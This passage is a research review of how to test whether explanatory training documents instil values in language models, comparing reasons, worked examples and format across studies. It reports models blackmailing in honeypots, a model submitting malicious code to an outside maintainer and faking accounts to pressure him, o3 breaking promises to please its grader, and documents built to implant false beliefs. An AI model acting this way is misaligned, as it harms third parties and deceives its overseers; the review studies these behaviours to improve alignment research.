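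Models may still suspect that they are being tested, whatever the experimenter does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so the task alone gives a well-informed model reason to doubt that the scenario is real. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test is a poor solution, because the models in the two arms may voice suspicion in different scenarios, and the remaining sets of scenarios would then no longer match.

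*A testable framework for AI alignment* recommends a better approach, which is to run each arm in matched observed and unobserved conditions. For example, the Explained arm might make the honest entry 85% of the time when the prompt mentions monitoring and 75% when it doesn't, while the Bare arm does so 70% and 66% of the time. Explanations would then have a 15-point advantage under observation but only a 9-point advantage without it. The other 6 points would depend on telling the model that someone is watching.

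## Do explanatory documents teach through their reasons or through the examples inside them?

In Dispatch, the documents that helped models follow the two withheld clauses also contained worked examples of those clauses, so the models may have learned from the reasons or imitated the examples. Most studies that train on documents have this problem, because someone explaining why an assistant should keep honest records will naturally describe an assistant that kept them.

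Explanatory documents combine a *format* (ordinary prose or chat), *reasons* (why the behaviour is right) and *examples* (an AI behaving that way in a particular case). We can attribute an effect to one of these only if an experiment varies it and keeps the other two the same.

### Two memos about the same rule

Baines and colleagues came closest to isolating the examples. Their pipeline covered every topic with two kinds of document. Worked documents apply the rule to a particular case and reach a decision, while descriptive ones (which they call "qualitative") discuss the practice without working through a case. The usual corpus contains about equal amounts of each.

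They published a matched pair. Both texts are company-wide memos about correcting allocation records, written for the same audience. Both concern the deferral tie-break, which applies when crews have done the same number of runs this year and have waited equally long since their last one. The worked memo describes a run for which four crews had tied in this way:

| Crew | Deferrals this quarter | Registry rank |
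|---|---|---|
| Pearltide | 4 | 104 |
| Quartzwind | 3 | 88 |
| Foxstar | 2 | 12 |
| Harborlight | 1 | 45 |

An operator had given the run to Foxstar because of its low registry rank. The memo explains that deferrals come first and corrects the entry to Pearltide.

The descriptive memo presents the same tie-break as office procedure. It covers what the deferral count measures, which form to file when somebody skips it, and who signs the correction. It doesn't list candidates or make a final assignment, but it does describe two hypothetical crews, Nettlewave and Pinewake, that are tied on the earlier measures and have three deferrals and one respectively. It states that the higher figure takes precedence, so readers can infer that Nettlewave gets the run. The instructions to the writing model allowed short illustrations like this, as long as the document did not follow a set of crews through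 the whole procedure to a selection. Descriptive documents therefore do contain cases, though fewer and less detailed ones than worked documents.

### The effect of removing the worked cases

For the main test, Baines and colleagues removed the worked documents about the two withheld clauses and added descriptive documents about the same clauses until the token count matched. They kept the worked cases for the other five clauses. They trained GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 3 27B on the new corpus, then put them through the usual chat stage and trained them on demonstrations that openly followed those five clauses.

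Removing the worked cases reduced the benefit of the documents on the withheld clauses in both models. The size of the reduction is unclear, because Baines and colleagues write that the uplift is "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma. Each number could be the share of the gain that disappeared or the share that remained:

| Model | Gain with worked cases | Remaining gain if the number is the share lost | Remaining gain if it is the share kept |
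|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 34 points (19% to 53%) | 9 points (to 28%) | 25 points (to 44%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 points (26% to 37%) | 7 points (to 33%) | 4 points (to 30%) |

Overall, the paper concludes that models learn a rule robustly only if they see demonstrations of it at some stage. This conclusion fits the larger loss for GLM-4.5-Air better, but it doesn't settle whether explanatory documents teach through their reasons or their examples.

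The Gemma result is too small to interpret under either reading. After ambiguous demonstrations, Gemma trained on the altered corpus followed the Charter in 64% of choices that depended on the other five clauses, versus 75% with the usual corpus. The altered corpus still had worked cases for those clauses, so most of this 11-point difference probably comes from chance or a small difference in training settings. A change of 4 or 7 points on the withheld clauses could easily have the same causes.

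A second experiment gives a clearer answer. Baines and colleagues removed the worked cases for *all* the clauses and trained Gemma 3 12B on 50 million tokens of purely descriptive documents. The table shows how often each model chose the Charter's crew when another crew was cheaper:

| Documents | Before demonstrations | After ambiguous demonstrations | After demonstrations of which 2% clearly favoured the Charter |
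|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only (control) | 7% | 22% | 65% |
| Charter, worked and descriptive | 38% | 65% | 88% |
| Charter, descriptive only | 38% | 37% | 80% |

After ambiguous demonstrations, the mixed documents raised Charter-following by 43 points and the descriptive ones by 15. These are single training runs, but four controls of this model scored between 18% and 29%, so the 28-point gap is probably not due to chance. In another run from the same study, 5 million tokens of the mixed documents were enough to bring the model to 39%, and a descriptive corpus ten times as large did no better.

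Before any demonstrations, the worked cases made no difference, since both Charter models chose the Charter's crew 38% of the time. (The control's 7% mostly reflects answers that the grading script couldn't read.) The worked cases made a difference only after the ambiguous demonstrations, possibly because a worked case looks like a demonstration, with a list of crews, a comparison and an assignment, so the model more readily treats the demonstrations as instances of the Charter.

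The last column supports this account. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations in the fine-tuning data with cases where the clerk chose the Charter's crew over a cheaper one, the gap between the two Charter models shrank from 28 points to 8. These few clear examples made up for most of what the documents had lost.

None of this directly tests the effect of reasons. The researchers told the writer of both kinds of document to make visible the clerk's aim of applying the Charter exactly. This supplies a motive but no argument that the Charter deserves to be followed. Some descriptive documents do contain such an argument. In one, a fictional auditor explains that clerks must ignore everything outside the listed criteria because otherwise nobody could later check whether an allocation was lawful. But the researchers didn't ask for arguments like this or compare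 documents with and without them. The experiment shows that description is a poor substitute for examples, but a corpus that argued well for the Charter might do better than 37% without any worked cases.

### Documents, chats and stories about Claude's constitution

The largest reported effect of explanatory documents on behaviour comes from Kutasov and colleagues. Training on a large collection of documents about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on positive fictional stories, cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario, so the model must have generalised from something in the documents.

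The comparison can't show which part of the documents had the effect, because the baseline model had none of them. The instructions for writing the documents allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations, and required Claude's behaviour in them to follow the constitution. They also recommended stories about well-behaved AIs. The corpus therefore contains many demonstrations as well as discussion of principles, and it adds a great deal of text. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of such material reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate kept falling as the collection grew.

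Kutasov and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates the effect of format fairly well. For each document, Claude wrote a question that a user might ask, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the assistant's answer. The reasons and examples were almost the same in both versions. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the question-and-answer versions. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. All of these tests were questions about the constitution, so the comparison doesn't show whether the format affects blackmail.

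The researchers suggest that a chat in which an assistant states something new about itself is ambiguous evidence. A model trained on it could learn that the statement is true, or that assistants make up answers to such questions. An article about the constitution is less likely to teach the model to make things up.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared styles of document. The best ones imitated ordinary internet text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The researchers believe that discussion works better than prescription because it lets the model explore the details. Of their results, this comes closest to evidence that documents teach through their reasons, but the successful documents also varied more in form, which they believe helped too.

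The researchers used stories to try to teach motives directly, since a narrator can report a character's reasons for an action as well as the action itself. They generated about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about an AI with good "mental health", meaning that it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories had ordinary settings and nothing to do with blackmail. When the researchers added them to their earlier documents, misconduct in the honeypots fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

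However, every story combines an example with a motive, and adding the stories also increased the amount of text. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well. Researchers could test whether the narrated reasons matter by keeping each story's plot and dialogue but replacing the character's thoughts with an equal amount of scenery. If the edited stories worked as well, the reasons would have added nothing.

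Tice and colleagues found that documents about an AI facing high-stakes choices appeared to reduce misaligned choices more than general stories about good AIs did. This is some evidence that the subject of the examples matters, though they call for more research before anyone relies on it. The high-stakes documents also give the AI's reasons, so their advantage could come from examples closer to the choices being tested, more relevant reasons, or both.

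### How deeply documents can implant a belief

The evidence on what makes documents teach *facts* is much better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that presented it as true, such as articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of web pages.

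They then tested whether the model really held the belief or only repeated it:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model might write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers warned the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They checked whether the model's internal activity for the false claim resembled its activity for true statements.

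Documents usually produced beliefs that held up, except when the claim, such as a false law of gravity, plainly contradicted basic knowledge. Models that got the claim only from a system prompt also used it in other tasks, but they often abandoned it under challenge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness even in models trained to believe whatever facts their prompt supplied. Those beliefs gave way more easily in long arguments than beliefs learned from documents about the particular fact.

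Several experiments by Slocum and colleagues give evidence about what documents contribute apart from reasons. In one, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only their variety. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much worse when the model had to use the claim in a related problem. In another, realistic documents worked better than plain expository text with the same number of tokens. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference.

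Variety is therefore a serious confound for a study of explanations. There are more ways to discuss why honest records matter than to repeat that assistants keep them. If the Explained arm's documents are more varied, they may influence the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations more strongly, even if their arguments have no effect. Both arms need the same mixture of document types, settings and audiences.

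Slocum and colleagues also found that chats implanted false facts less well than documents when only the assistant's words counted towards the loss, as is normal in fine-tuning on chats. When they counted the user's words too, chats worked just as well as documents. Kutasov and colleagues cite this work for the claim that documents teach better than chats, but at least for facts, the usual disadvantage of chats may come from how researchers train on them. A fair test of format should count every word towards the loss in both versions.

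In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on pairs scored 40%. But the model trained on pairs learned only from the assistant's short answers, about 0.19 million tokens, while the other learned from 5.12 million, 27 times as many. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that they compared two whole training procedures, so the result can't be credited to the format.

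They deliberately left moral arguments out of their documents and never wrote that the model should care about animals. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work and associated it with efficiency and innovation. The high score suggests that documents can influence how a model reasons about a value without making a moral argument for it. The documents did give practical reasons, though. The experiment also provides little evidence about conduct, because an automatic judge scored the model's written answers.

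Slocum and colleagues caution that they implanted isolated facts, not normative beliefs. A model may firmly believe that its developer wants honest records and still enter the false date.

### Explaining what not to do

An explanation often describes a wrong action in order to reject it. This could be a weakness, because models can miss the negation. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations.

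The dialysis memo illustrates the risk. It says that assistants "do not falsify" records, which could make the model worse if training strengthens the link between assistants and falsified records more than it teaches the negation. It would be safer to say that assistants enter each check under the date staff did it. Developers already take some such precautions. Baines and colleagues designed their Charter documents never to deliberately name and reject the profit rule. Kutasov and colleagues told Claude to avoid examples of a model violating the constitution, in case they taught the trained model that it behaves this way.

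A study of reasons can't avoid negations entirely, because an argument against backdating has to mention backdating. The Explained arm will therefore tend to contain more negations than an arm that only describes correct entries, and these could hide a real benefit from the reasons. One remedy is to write every explanation twice, once to describe what to do ("the nurse needs the true date to judge whether the machine is safe") and once to describe what to avoid ("a false date would mislead the nurse"). If only the positive version helps, the negations probably hid the benefit in the other version.

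### A design that separates format, reasons and examples

With two settings for each ingredient, an experimenter needs eight groups of models. Four come from writing every planned document in four versions:

| | No example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | "Our assistants record each check under the date on which staff did it." | "A supervisor asked for Friday's date on a check done on Monday. The assistant entered Monday and marked the check as late." |
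| **With a reason** | "Our assistants record each check under the date on which staff did it, because nurses use the log to judge whether a machine is safe." | The account of the supervisor's request, followed by the reason about the nurses |

The other four groups would get the same texts as questions and answers, with every word counting towards the loss. A planner without access to the four versions would choose the topics and document types, as in Dispatch. Placebo text, such as details of the log's layout, would make all versions the same length. Every group would then go through the same chat stage and the same ambiguous demonstrations before being tested on its actions.

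With *R* again as the share of intended actions:

*Effect of reasons* = average *R* of the four groups with reasons − average *R* of the four groups without

The experimenter can calculate the effects of examples and format in the same way, and should also calculate the interaction between reasons and examples, averaged over the two formats. If this interaction is large and positive, documents that give only reasons may seem ineffective even though their reasons are useful alongside examples.

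Each of the eight groups needs only a few runs, because every run contributes to the estimate of every effect. The scores of the four Gemma 3 12B controls had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With similar variation and three runs per group (24 in all), the standard error would be about 2 points for each main effect and 4 points for the interaction. The study could easily detect an effect as large as that of the worked cases, and would probably detect a 6-point benefit from reasons.

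The hardest part would be keeping examples out of the versions that should have none. Reasons usually mention a person, such as the nurse who reads the log, which is harmless as long as the text doesn't also show how an assistant handled a particular request. To check, the experimenter could give a judge each document from the groups without examples, along with several specific cases, and ask whether the document settles any of them by describing that same case. The descriptive memo about Nettlewave and Pinewake would fail this check.

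## How can applying a value be told apart from reciting it or from being more capable?

Suppose an experiment with balanced documents finds that including reasons raises the share of honest entries in the dialysis log by 6 percentage points. The models may now give honesty more weight. But the reasons could also have taught them to state the principle, agree with it when asked, or follow a long and confusing email thread. Any of these can raise a score on a test of values, so each needs its own measurement.

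| What may have improved | How to measure it in the dialysis case |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the principle | Ask which principles an assistant that keeps records should follow, and count how many of the trained ones it names |
| Endorsement | Describe the supervisor's request and ask, "What do you think the assistant should do?" |
| Action at a cost | Give the model the log and the request, raise the cost of an honest entry from a minute's extra work to a closed ward, and count the honest entries at each cost |
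| Competence | Ask on which day staff did the check and who will read the log, and have the model make an ordinary entry with the same tools |

Each measurement needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has just explained why records matter may act differently in its next turn. If explanations raise endorsement by 20 points but honest entries by only 2, they have mostly taught the model to recite the value.

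### Knowing and endorsing a principle without acting on it

Google DeepMind measured knowledge with abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?" A grading model scored each point in an answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait in the team's document, and the team averaged the scores. Document training raised the average much more than demonstration fine-tuning alone did. But the team's first document-trained models recalled the traits better without reliably showing them in conversation, and behaviour improved later.

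Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic that knowledge and action are linked. They compared experimental models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents about Claude's constitution. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised the content and also "somewhat" internalised it.

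The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models with better recall had often trained on more documents, which could independently improve recall and reduce blackmail. A better check would hold the number of training tokens constant and test whether models that recall more still behave better. Kutasov and colleagues also report that in one case reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on open-ended questions, and they do not know why.

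Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference persisted when the fine-tuning data included high-quality responses in line with the constitution, and also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The wording also matters for measurement, because a model can answer the question about Claude from what it has read about a character. That question therefore tests knowledge, and only the question about "you" comes close to testing endorsement.

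Even a sincere-sounding answer to that question may not predict how a model acts. Baines and colleagues compared two copies of GLM-4.5-Air that had been trained on the same Charter documents. They then trained one copy on the usual ambiguous demonstrations and the other on the same set with 2% changed so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the Charter called for. In chat, the two models were about equally accurate about the Charter's clauses, recited them about equally often and claimed to prefer rules to profit at similar rates. When they had to assign a crew, the first followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second 13%.

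The difference became clearer when the researchers varied the price of the crew the Charter called for. Unlike the first model, the second followed the Charter less and less as that crew became more expensive. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

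A much more serious case of the same inconsistency occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. On long tasks, a summary of the work so far periodically replaces the full transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each version, they let the model continue the task in a simulation from just before the submission, and separately asked it about the attack.

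With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model had the same summary when it answered and when it acted, so missing information can't explain the difference between its answers and its actions.

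Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Some models may also have doubted that anything in the simulation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

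A comparison of the Explained and Bare arms could use this method. The experimenter would give both arms the same scenarios, once as a question and once as a task, and report how often each model endorses the honest entry but doesn't make it. If this happens more often in the Explained arm, the explanations have improved the model's answers more than its actions.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

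A model can also do better on a test of values because it has become better at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to find out which safety benchmarks are open to this. Their title is a term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. **Score general ability.** Collect many models' results on a range of capability benchmarks. Standardise the results and find the weighted combination along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
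2. **Score safety.** Run the same models on a safety benchmark, with the scale arranged so that higher means safer.
3. **Correlate the rankings.** Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

For 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, the single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Ren and colleagues give the correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means a coefficient of 0.822:

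| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the question open | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
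| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

More capable models were much better at recognising what is ethical and somewhat worse at two tests of how they tend to behave. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish moral *knowledge* from *propensities*, but warn against assuming, without measuring, that a test of propensities is independent of capability. They also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. In an experiment on explanations, a gain on a benchmark like ETHICS would be very weak evidence of better values, since a model that simply reads more carefully would also score higher.

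In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept rank models in the same order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of bias, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Some benchmarks agreed more because they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they shared a subject. An advantage on one honesty test may therefore reflect only that test or its format, so an experimenter needs several honesty tests in different formats.

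In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with how models behaved as agents. More capable models succeeded more often at multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in scenarios from the agentic misalignment research (−0.44). The second correlation came from 21 models. It shrank to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the group to 40, although the data are too noisy to establish that the relationship differs between the groups. Among models from the same developer, this correlation averaged close to zero.

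Numbers like these can't provide a standard correction for capability, because the relationship changes with the test and the set of models. Comparing different companies' models also doesn't show what would happen if one model became more capable. *Safetywashing* is most useful for choosing a test before an experiment, and it can't be used to correct the results afterwards.

There is also a conceptual objection to inferring from a model's capability that it is more or less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety is a normative matter concerning the potential to cause harm, while capability describes how well a model performs. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at nearly everything, but it could count as less safe because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. In the dialysis log example, a better understanding of hospital records would help a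 model explain a late entry to an inspector, but also write a convincing false entry.

### Reasons can raise or lower competence

Training on explanations often changes a model's competence too, which complicates the comparison. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, each with 20,000 training examples. They trained one version on the answers alone and another on a *rationale* (written reasoning) followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

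Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets. The gains tended to be larger on harder tasks when the researchers measured difficulty by the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone or by the length of LLaMA-2's reasoning, but they showed no clear relationship to the length of GPT-3.5's reasoning. Rationales also helped on some tasks and hurt on others with other models, prompts and training settings.

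These results include the effect of writing out reasoning during the test, and they come from tasks with correct answers, not tests of values. But they make it hard to assume that competence favours the Explained arm. If the same pattern holds for tests of values, a scenario with dozens of emails could make explanations look good because it requires a lot of reasoning, while a simple question about a date could make them look bad. Reporting easy and hard scenarios separately would reveal this.

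### Why correcting for capability afterwards can mislead

If the Explained models turn out to be more capable, correcting for the difference can produce the wrong answer. For example, an experimenter might compare only Explained and Bare models with the same capability score, but the explanations helped determine which models have that score.

Suppose that capability has no influence on honesty in the test. Some training runs happen to go smoothly, which makes a model 5 points better on the capability test and, separately, 10 points more honest. Explanations have effects of exactly the same size, whichever kind of run it is. The results would be:

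| Training run | Capability score | Honest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bare, rough run | 60 | 50% |
| Bare, smooth run | 65 | 60% |
| Explained, rough run | 65 | 60% |
| Explained, smooth run | 70 | 70% |

Explanations add 10 points of honesty in both kinds of run. But comparing the two models that score 65 matches a lucky Bare run with an unlucky Explained one, so an experimenter will find no difference and wrongly conclude that explanations only improved capability. Adjusting statistically for the score has the same problem.

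The adjustment can also remove too little. Wang and colleagues note that their knowledge tests do not measure tool use or planning. If explanations made a model better at handling email but no better at science questions, adjusting for science scores would remove none of that benefit, and the benefit would look like a change of values.

Adjusting for capability *before* training is safe because later explanations can't have affected it, but it achieves little if both arms start from the same model. The competence questions in the first table are still worth asking because they show whether the arms differ in competence and roughly where. The experimenter needs another arm to find out how much that difference contributes to the result.

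### An arm that explains a different value

The better control trains a third group of models on explanations that are just as rich but argue for something else. Unlike placebo text, these explanations contain real arguments. For example, all three arms could train on the same demonstrations, which show an assistant keeping honest records and protecting patients' privacy. The Bare arm would get no reasons, one Explained arm would get reasons for honesty, and the other would get reasons for privacy. The same writer would produce both sets of reasons, at the same length and with the same amount of revision. Every model would then take an honesty test and a privacy test. With invented results:

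| Reasons in the training data | Honesty test | Privacy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| For honesty | 68% | 56% |
| For privacy | 57% | 70% |

On the honesty test, the experimenter can now divide the gain of 18 points in two:

*General gain* = *R*(reasons for privacy) − *R*(no reasons) = 57 − 50 = 7 points

*Value-specific gain* = *R*(reasons for honesty) − *R*(reasons for privacy) = 68 − 57 = 11 points

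If training on any careful argument makes a model more attentive or better at long emails, both Explained arms should improve on both tests. Only a lesson about honesty should help the honesty arm more than the privacy arm on the honesty test. The privacy test provides a second estimate, 70 − 56 = 14 points. Using both tests matters because one set of reasons might be better written, in which case its arm would do better on both.

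The general gain may come from something other than competence. Arguments for privacy might make a model more conscientious overall, or more alert to ethical questions, as OpenAI suspected its documents had done. Values can also be related, so training a model to protect patients may make it more honest with the nurses who treat them. The value-specific gain would then understate what the reasons for honesty taught. Liu and colleagues' method for predicting transfer between values could help researchers choose a pair with little overlap. A further arm could train a model on explanations with no moral content, such as why hospital logs use the 24-hour clock. If those explanations raised honesty as much as the arguments for privacy did, a general concern for ethics probably wouldn't explain the general gain.

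Dispatch already has part of this structure, with its Charter, profit and control models. Better reading of shipping manifests could not have made the Charter model more likely to choose the Charter's crew and the profit model more likely to choose the cheapest. But the two values compete on a single test, so the test can't reveal a general gain. An experiment on explanations would do better to use values that don't oppose each other and test each one separately.

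### When lost capability looks like virtue

Training can also make a model less capable, which raises its score on many safety tests. Google DeepMind had this problem when it began document training from a model that had already learned to chat and use tools, in addition to the loss of tool use caused by its synthetic chats. The team then had to distinguish models that declined to make a tool call from those that had forgotten how. It suggests starting from a model that has only had pretraining and mixing ordinary chat data into the later fine-tuning. It also tracked general chat quality and performance on a software benchmark, and both were mostly unchanged in its main results. Those checks could still miss a narrow loss, such as trouble with one hospital database.

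Some benchmarks wrongly count a lack of ability as safety. AgentHarm, one of the tests Wang and colleagues studied, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest by this measure of the 18 models they compared across three benchmarks. It is a small model with one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions. We can't tell from its AgentHarm score how much of its safety came from refusing.

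Blanket suspicion can earn a good score too. In R-Judge, another benchmark in the study, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels them safe or unsafe. About 53% are unsafe. The headline metric, *F1*, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Labelling everything unsafe gives:

*F1* = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

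This beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. A test of honest record-keeping therefore needs cases where the right action is to do as the supervisor asks. For example, the supervisor might ask to change a check's date from Monday to Friday because staff did the check on Friday and a colleague entered Monday by mistake. A model that has learned to refuse every change of date would fail such a case.

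The reasons a model gives for holding back can help show whether it acted on principle or lacked the ability. In a follow-up test with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code to an outside target. But Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its task in its reasoning, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable version of GPT-5.5 might have delivered the code. This evidence is only indicative, because written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, and the newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested.

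In the dialysis case, the experimenter can count three outcomes instead of two. With invented numbers:

| | Honest entry | False entry | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arm | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Explained arm | 55% | 5% | 40% |

False entries fall from 20% to 5% with explanations, which is a large improvement, but the Explained models also keep fewer honest records. If they fail to make ordinary entries about as often as difficult ones, most of the missing entries probably reflect lost skill. If they make ordinary entries without trouble, they are avoiding the difficult cases, which may be better than lying but isn't what the training was meant to teach.

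Rising competence can also hide a failure to apply a rule. In Python 4, models solved more problems while working around the rules they had only read about. Baines and colleagues detected these workarounds with automatic pattern checks and a language model that judged the code. On separate problems that each called for one rule, the results differed greatly between rules. The 12-billion-parameter model used the built-in operator for multiplying matrices 94% of the time before it saw any demonstrations, 12% after 256 and 2% after 1,024. But the largest model's use of the language's format for large numbers rose slightly, from 57% before demonstrations to 63% after 1,024.

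Reinforcement learning on a 31-billion-parameter model was more successful. The model used the undemonstrated rules more often as training went on, but this levelled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules climbed above 70%. Its coding success also rose, again almost entirely through workarounds on problems that called for undemonstrated rules. Similarly, if a model keeps the log accurate only because the database rejects false dates, the log's accuracy doesn't show whether the model is honest.

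### Finding the motive behind identical behaviour

A competent model may act well, even to its own disadvantage, only because it expects approval. When the honest action is also the one likely to be approved, its behaviour won't show which motive it follows. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that give them different beliefs. One copy's documents imply that the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents imply the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking the grader's approval.

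The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning for capabilities, without any safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 points |
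| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise nearly every time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it could have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may disbelieve them or guess that it is being tested. They compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model because both sets of documents discuss honesty and promises, and they suspect that this alone made the models break fewer promises.

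Baines and colleagues cite Vella Zarb and others (2026), who also implant knowledge to distinguish motives behind the same behaviour. Either approach would work for comparing the Explained and Bare arms. If beliefs about the grader change the Bare models' entries by 40 points and the Explained models' by 10, explanations have made honesty less dependent on approval, even if both arms score the same on the ordinary test.

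The method could also test whether a model acts on the reason it learned. One set of documents would describe nurses who consult the log before every treatment, and the other a hospital where nurses work only from the machine's display. A model that keeps honest records for the nurses' sake should be less willing in the second hospital to close a ward over a late entry, while one that follows honest record-keeping as a rule should act the same in both. A large difference would show that the model acts on the reason, but also that its honesty depends on that reason.

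## Does an advantage last when data are added or training continues?

Suppose the Explained arm keeps more honest records than the Bare arm after both have trained on 1,000 demonstrations. The reasons may have taught it something that plain demonstrations never would, or they may only have sped up its learning, in which case the Bare arm would catch up with more examples. A comparison at one data size can't tell these apart. Developers also usually go on to train a model on coding, mathematics and general conversation, and any of this could shrink or remove the advantage.

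### A head start or a lasting gap

The table gives invented rates of false entries in the dialysis log. Both versions of the Explained arm look the same at 1,000 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Bare arm | Explained arm with a head start | Explained arm with a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 16,000 | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 64,000 | 25% | 22.5% | 5% |

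The Bare arm's rate is levelling off at 20%, because each fourfold increase in data halves the distance that remains. With a head start, the Explained arm always does as well as the Bare arm would with four times as many demonstrations. If *B*(*n*) and *E*(*n*) are the two arms' rates after *n* demonstrations, then:

*Head start:* *E*(*n*) = *B*(4*n*)

The benefit shrinks from 20 points to 2.5 as the data grow. If the gap lasts, the benefit stays at 20 points, and adding more plain demonstrations would never bring the Bare arm down to 5%.

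A head start can still be valuable when good demonstrations are scarce or expensive. Researchers often report it as a saving, such as "four times less data", but this figure is unreliable where the curve is nearly flat. Going from 64,000 to 256,000 demonstrations would improve the Bare arm by only 2.5 points, so 2.5 points of luck in one training run could look like a fourfold saving. An experimenter needs several data sizes, repeated runs at the largest ones, and a test hard enough that neither arm reaches zero.

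Most studies of whether an advantage lasts compare models trained on documents with models trained without them, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the reasons given in the documents make it last.

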